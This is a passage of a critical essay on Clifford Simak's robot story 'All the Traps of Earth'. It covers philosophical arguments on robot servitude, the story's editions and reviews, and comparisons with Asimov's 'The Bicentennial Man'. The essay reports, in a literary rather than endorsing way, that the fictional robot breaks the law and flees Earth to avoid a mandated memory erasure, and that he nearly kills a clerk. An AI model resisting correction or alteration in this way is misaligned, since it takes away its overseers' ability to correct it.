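Philosophers have since argued over whether it would be wrong to build robots that want to serve. Petersen (2007) defends the practice in *The ethics of robot servitude*. His example is a robot, fully a person, designed from scratch to love doing laundry. Because this particular robot would never have existed without that design, its makers have not reduced a philosopher to washing clothes. Petersen does hold that forcing a robot to work against its will is slavery, and he is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person. In his view, a robot that reasons its way out of its task is free to leave, and it is wrong to give an existing person servile desires he would have rejected.

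By these standards, Earth wrongs Richard Daniel by owning him, even while he is happy to serve, and reorientation comes close to the forbidden kind of alteration. His service in Sleepy Hollow is acceptable on either reading. If he chose it freely, he belongs to what Petersen calls the "Robot Volunteer Corps", which needs no defense. If someone built the wish to serve into him, he is still acting on his own wish, and nobody is holding him there.

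Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reply that willingness to serve is not enough, and that makers also owe a being of this kind a proper sense of its own worth. One of their examples, Robo-Jeeves, is a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and whose desires would need "sudden radical reorganization" if the owner died. Richard Daniel's moment as a vacant hulk looks a little like this, but he recovers within a few blocks, and he breaks the law to keep his own memories, which Robo-Jeeves would never do. Richard Daniel has strong self-respect as an individual, but he shows less respect for robots in general when he supposes that they may exist to bring new powers to humans.

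Makers also owe such a being time to explore other values and perhaps to reject the ones it began with. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two intelligent probes that both plunge gladly into the Sun for the sake of science. One has wanted to since it first existed. The other grew up, considered other lives and chose this one, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think its choice is more fully its own. Richard Daniel is closer to the second probe, mainly because of his voyage, during which he tries being an outlaw and a prophet and gives up both. He has to break the law to get this opportunity because nobody grants it to him.

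In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales takes a stricter view of design. He thinks even an AI made to want to promote the good would have impaired autonomy, and he objects to creating beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". His objection would apply to Richard Daniel's makers if they had built the purpose into him. If it grew out of his years with the Barringtons, he is more like a person whose upbringing has left him wanting to be useful. However, he had only one journey in which to question an upbringing that lasted six centuries.

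## Reception and place in robot fiction

Critics write mostly about the story's warmth, which some find excessive, and have said little about whether Richard Daniel freely chooses to serve. Publishers have reprinted the story many times since 1960, so it has never gone without readers for long. It is harder to call it a classic, because nearly all of those reprints are in collections of Simak's work, and some critics who admire him rank other stories higher.

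### Editions and translations

John W. Campbell at *Astounding* and Horace Gold at *Galaxy*, two of the field's leading editors, both rejected "All the Traps of Earth" before Robert Mills bought it, according to Adventures Fantastic. It appeared in the British edition of Mills's magazine in June 1960. In 1962 Doubleday made it the title story of a hardcover collection, *All the Traps of Earth and Other Stories*. The other eight stories in the book all came from *Galaxy*, according to Fantasy Literature.

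The hardcover cost $3.95. The Science Fiction Book Club chose it as a selection for May 1962 and sold it for $1.20, according to Author Wars' catalogue entry *All the Traps of Earth and Other Stories*. A fifty-cent paperback followed in June 1963. It dropped three of the nine stories but kept the title story, and Author Wars lists further printings in 1967 and 1974. In Britain, Four Square split the collection into two volumes in 1964, with the title story in the first. Avon reissued the full collection in 1979 and 1988.

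The story also appears in four retrospective collections, listed here with dates from The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction: *Best Science Fiction Stories of Clifford Simak* (1967), *Skirmish* (1977), *The Creator and Other Stories* (1993) and *I Am Crying All Inside* (2015). The 2015 collection is the first volume of a complete edition of Simak's short fiction. Two other retrospectives, from 1975 and 1996, do not include the story. According to BookBrainz, Tony Westermayr translated it into German as "Der einsame Roboter" ("The Lonely Robot"), a title that suits the first half of the story better than the end.

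Adventures Fantastic calls this one of Simak's most reprinted stories, but Author Wars' list of English-language printings includes only one multi-author anthology, *Space Pioneers* (2018), edited by Hank Davis and Christopher Ruocchio. Selection for an anthology is better evidence of a story's reputation than inclusion in a Simak collection, whose buyers already like him, because the editor has to choose the story over other writers' work. Going by that list, no anthology editor chose this one for 58 years, although at least three anthologies of robot stories came out in the 1960s alone.

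The story's length may explain some of this, since a long novelette takes up a lot of room in an anthology. But according to SF Magazines' *Year's Best S-F 5th Annual Edition, edited by Judith Merril, 1960*, Merril's best-of-the-year volume for 1960 includes another of Simak's novelettes, "A Death in the House". He had published it only five months before "All the Traps of Earth". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction ranks it with the Hugo-winning "The Big Front Yard" as a high point of those years. His other two Hugos went to the novel *Way Station* and a late story, "Grotto of the Dancing Deer".

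### Reviews

According to Author Wars, P. Schuyler Miller reviewed the new collection in *Analog*, formerly *Astounding*, in June 1962. Campbell, who had rejected the title story, was still the magazine's editor.

Later reviewers mostly like the story. Fantasy Literature calls it "warm, wonderful and winning", though the same reviewer loved all nine stories in the book. The review also quotes the Scottish critic David Pringle, who found the stories "limpidly written and very enjoyable" without singling this one out. Adventures Fantastic says the sadness of the opening inventory immediately wins the reader's sympathy for the robot. It also prefers Simak's robots to Isaac Asimov's, which it finds "cold and calculating".

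*All the Traps of Earth* (2014), a review on the blog A Jagged Orbit, is less enthusiastic and finds that the story "treads familiar ground". The long-lived family, the robot domestic, the dogs and the perfect autumn afternoon all appear in Simak's other work, from the 1940s to the 1980s. The review ranks "The Big Front Yard" and *Way Station* higher, but calls this "a solid story" and a very good place to start reading him. These judgments are compatible, because a story with so many of Simak's usual elements will seem stale to his regular readers but useful to new ones. The review does find Richard Daniel unusual, because Simak developed him much more fully than his other robots and gave him criminal impulses and a contempt for humans.

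Publishers Weekly's *Creator* (1994), a review of the 1993 collection, uses Richard Daniel as an example of Simak's distrust of technological progress. According to the review, Simak's characters worry more about what will be lost than about what will be gained. This describes Richard Daniel well in the lawyer's office, but less well later, when he enjoys his new body and power.

The best evidence for calling the story a classic is Baen's *Preface*, which introduces an anthology of newer robot stories. It dates the heyday of the robot story from the 1940s to the early 1960s and lists the works that made it so, including Simak's *City* and "All the Traps of Earth", Asimov's robot novels and Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety". It does not explain what is good about "All the Traps of Earth".

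Publishers have not always described the story accurately. A paperback blurb reproduced by PaperbackSwap describes the hero as "a messiah hunted by the men he must save." In the story, he dreams of saving robots, not men, and nobody in the village he ends up helping is hunting him.

### The charge of sentimentality

The harshest judgment is a single clause in *Robots*, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's history of the theme. Many robot stories of the late 1930s were "saccharine", such as Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", in which a man marries the ideal mechanical woman. Writers grew more suspicious of machines after the atom bomb. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots follow their orders to protect people so literally that they will tranquilize or lobotomize anyone who is unhappy. Humor and irony came in toward the end of the 1950s. Then, according to the entry, the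 "old sentimentality returned to the robot story in full force" with Simak. The entry gives no reasons and moves on to Ray Bradbury's "I Sing the Body Electric!" (1969), which it rates as much worse.

Writing is sentimental when it calls for more feeling than the facts support, usually by playing down whatever would complicate that feeling. The Barrington house is the obvious place to look for this in the story. The family owned Richard Daniel for six hundred years, and he remembers them as kind. According to the encyclopedia, Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", took it from the Czech for statute labor and meant the play partly as a comment on slavery. Richard Daniel, who runs away before an estate auction, is quite close to being in the position of an American slave. Yet he misses the house, and readers may find that picture too comfortable.

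Simak acknowledges the uncomfortable facts by opening with the robot, Richard Daniel, listing himself as property. Richard Daniel's affection for the family is his own, and it is believable in someone who has hardly ever left the house. But the story lacks a moment when he asks whether a kind family might have freed him.

The episode on the robot planet is much harder to call sentimental. The encyclopedia's examples from around 1940 include robots who nobly sacrifice themselves, whereas Richard Daniel raises a steel bar to kill the clerk Hubert. But Simak never makes him answer for what he did, and the episode would be stronger evidence against the charge of sentimentality if he had suffered some consequence.

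Sleepy Hollow has a dog, a sick baby and golden autumn weather, so a critic might find the scene too sentimental. But Simak calls the robot's need to be needed a fatal trap, which leaves room to doubt that the robot is choosing freely. Neither Fantasy Literature, which praises the story's warmth, nor the encyclopedia mentions the steel bar. Both verdicts fit the opening in the house and the ending in the village better than the events in between.

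This is a common complaint about Simak. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review Clifford D. Simak's The Worlds of Clifford Simak* (2026) found that another of his collections, from 1960, leaned toward his "goofy and sentimental side" and lacked the "ruminative and grimy moments" the reviewer prefers. A reader who shares those preferences would probably enjoy the robot planet.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Simak describes him as a man of "strong moral convictions and little real concern for ideas". That is unfair to this story, in which a lawyer and a robot argue about identity in some detail before the main plot starts. But Simak drops the argument once the robot, Richard Daniel, leaves the house, and he never chooses between the robot's several theories about his own power.

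### Simak's other robots

Richard Daniel most resembles Jenkins, the robot butler in *City*. As Dewan notes, each becomes the last remaining member of the human family he served. The departing humans leave Jenkins to watch over a race of intelligent dogs who will inherit the Earth, but Richard Daniel has to find someone to look after. *City* is also colder about people. Most of them give up being human and go to live on Jupiter, and the dogs manage without them, whereas Richard Daniel wants humans back in his life.

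The encyclopedia calls the robots of *City* "perfect gentlemen's gentlemen rather than mere slaves", but its entry on Simak compares Jenkins's behavior in the early chapters to that of Stepin Fetchit, a Black film comedian known for playing lazy, servile characters. Richard Daniel, who defies the law and a ship's captain, is more independent.

Simak had already imagined robots winning their freedom in court in "How-2" (*Galaxy*, November 1954). In that story, a robot named Albert builds other robots, and the court case that follows frees him and the robots he has made. "All the Traps of Earth" sets the legal question aside. Richard Daniel, whose lawyer can offer him no hope, frees only himself.

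A third story, "Installment Plan" (1959), appears in the same collection as "All the Traps of Earth" and treats tampering with a robot's mind much more casually, as a convenience. A human trader works with a crew of wisecracking robots, and when he needs a salesman, he inserts a module called a transmog into a robot's head. Changing a robot's skills this way is, however, much less serious than erasing six centuries of memory.

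Dewan argues that all of Simak's robots have biological parts, and that the reader must infer them where Simak does not mention them. This claim is hard to accept in the case of Richard Daniel, who has a metal skull, expects his brain to rust one day and believes that robots have no instincts. It matters when comparing Simak with Asimov, whose best-known household robot deliberately acquires biological parts.

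### "The Bicentennial Man"

A commenter on Fantasy Literature's review wondered whether "All the Traps of Earth" was the basis for a Robin Williams film. That film, *Bicentennial Man* (1999), is based on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). The confusion is understandable, since Asimov's robot, Andrew Martin, also serves one family for generations, has his own money and gets into trouble for wearing clothes.

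Andrew, however, takes the opposite approach. He asks a court for his freedom and wins it, then spends many decades making himself more human, replacing his metal body with an organic one and designing artificial organs for it. Finally he asks the world's legislature to declare him a man. He concludes that people will never agree while his brain can last forever, so he has surgeons alter it to make him mortal. The declaration comes on his two-hundredth birthday, shortly before his death.

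If Richard Daniel is right about why the hundred-year law exists, human envy of a longer life is the obstacle both in his story and in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man." Asimov's humans can tolerate an immortal machine but not an immortal person, while Simak's can tolerate neither. Andrew gives up his life to meet the humans' objection, but Richard Daniel refuses to give up even his memories.

Dewan observes that Andrew is the only one of Asimov's robot protagonists to receive rights, and that he gets them only as he becomes more human. Richard Daniel never wants to be human, and he wins no legal recognition.

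Asimov's story goes further on robot rights, because Andrew's early court victory establishes that a robot can be free, while Richard Daniel leaves the law on Earth unchanged. Simak is more critical of the terms on which humans accept robots. Andrew accepts that he must die to make other people comfortable with him, and Asimov presents this as a triumph. The hundred-year law in Simak's story demands a milder sacrifice, the erasure of a robot's memory, and Richard Daniel flees Earth to avoid it.

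The encyclopedia treats "The Bicentennial Man" with more respect than Simak's story, saying that Asimov took the robot's "philosophical self-analysis to its logical conclusion". But Asimov's robot, Andrew, dies in bed, and his last thought is of the little girl he once served. That scene is at least as open to the charge of sentimentality as anything in Simak's Sleepy Hollow.

None of these critics suggests that Asimov borrowed from Simak. Emory University's index lists Asimov's essay "The Flickering Yardstick" in the same issue as the story, so he could easily have seen it. But the faithful robot who outlives his family was familiar long before 1976, thanks in part to Jenkins.
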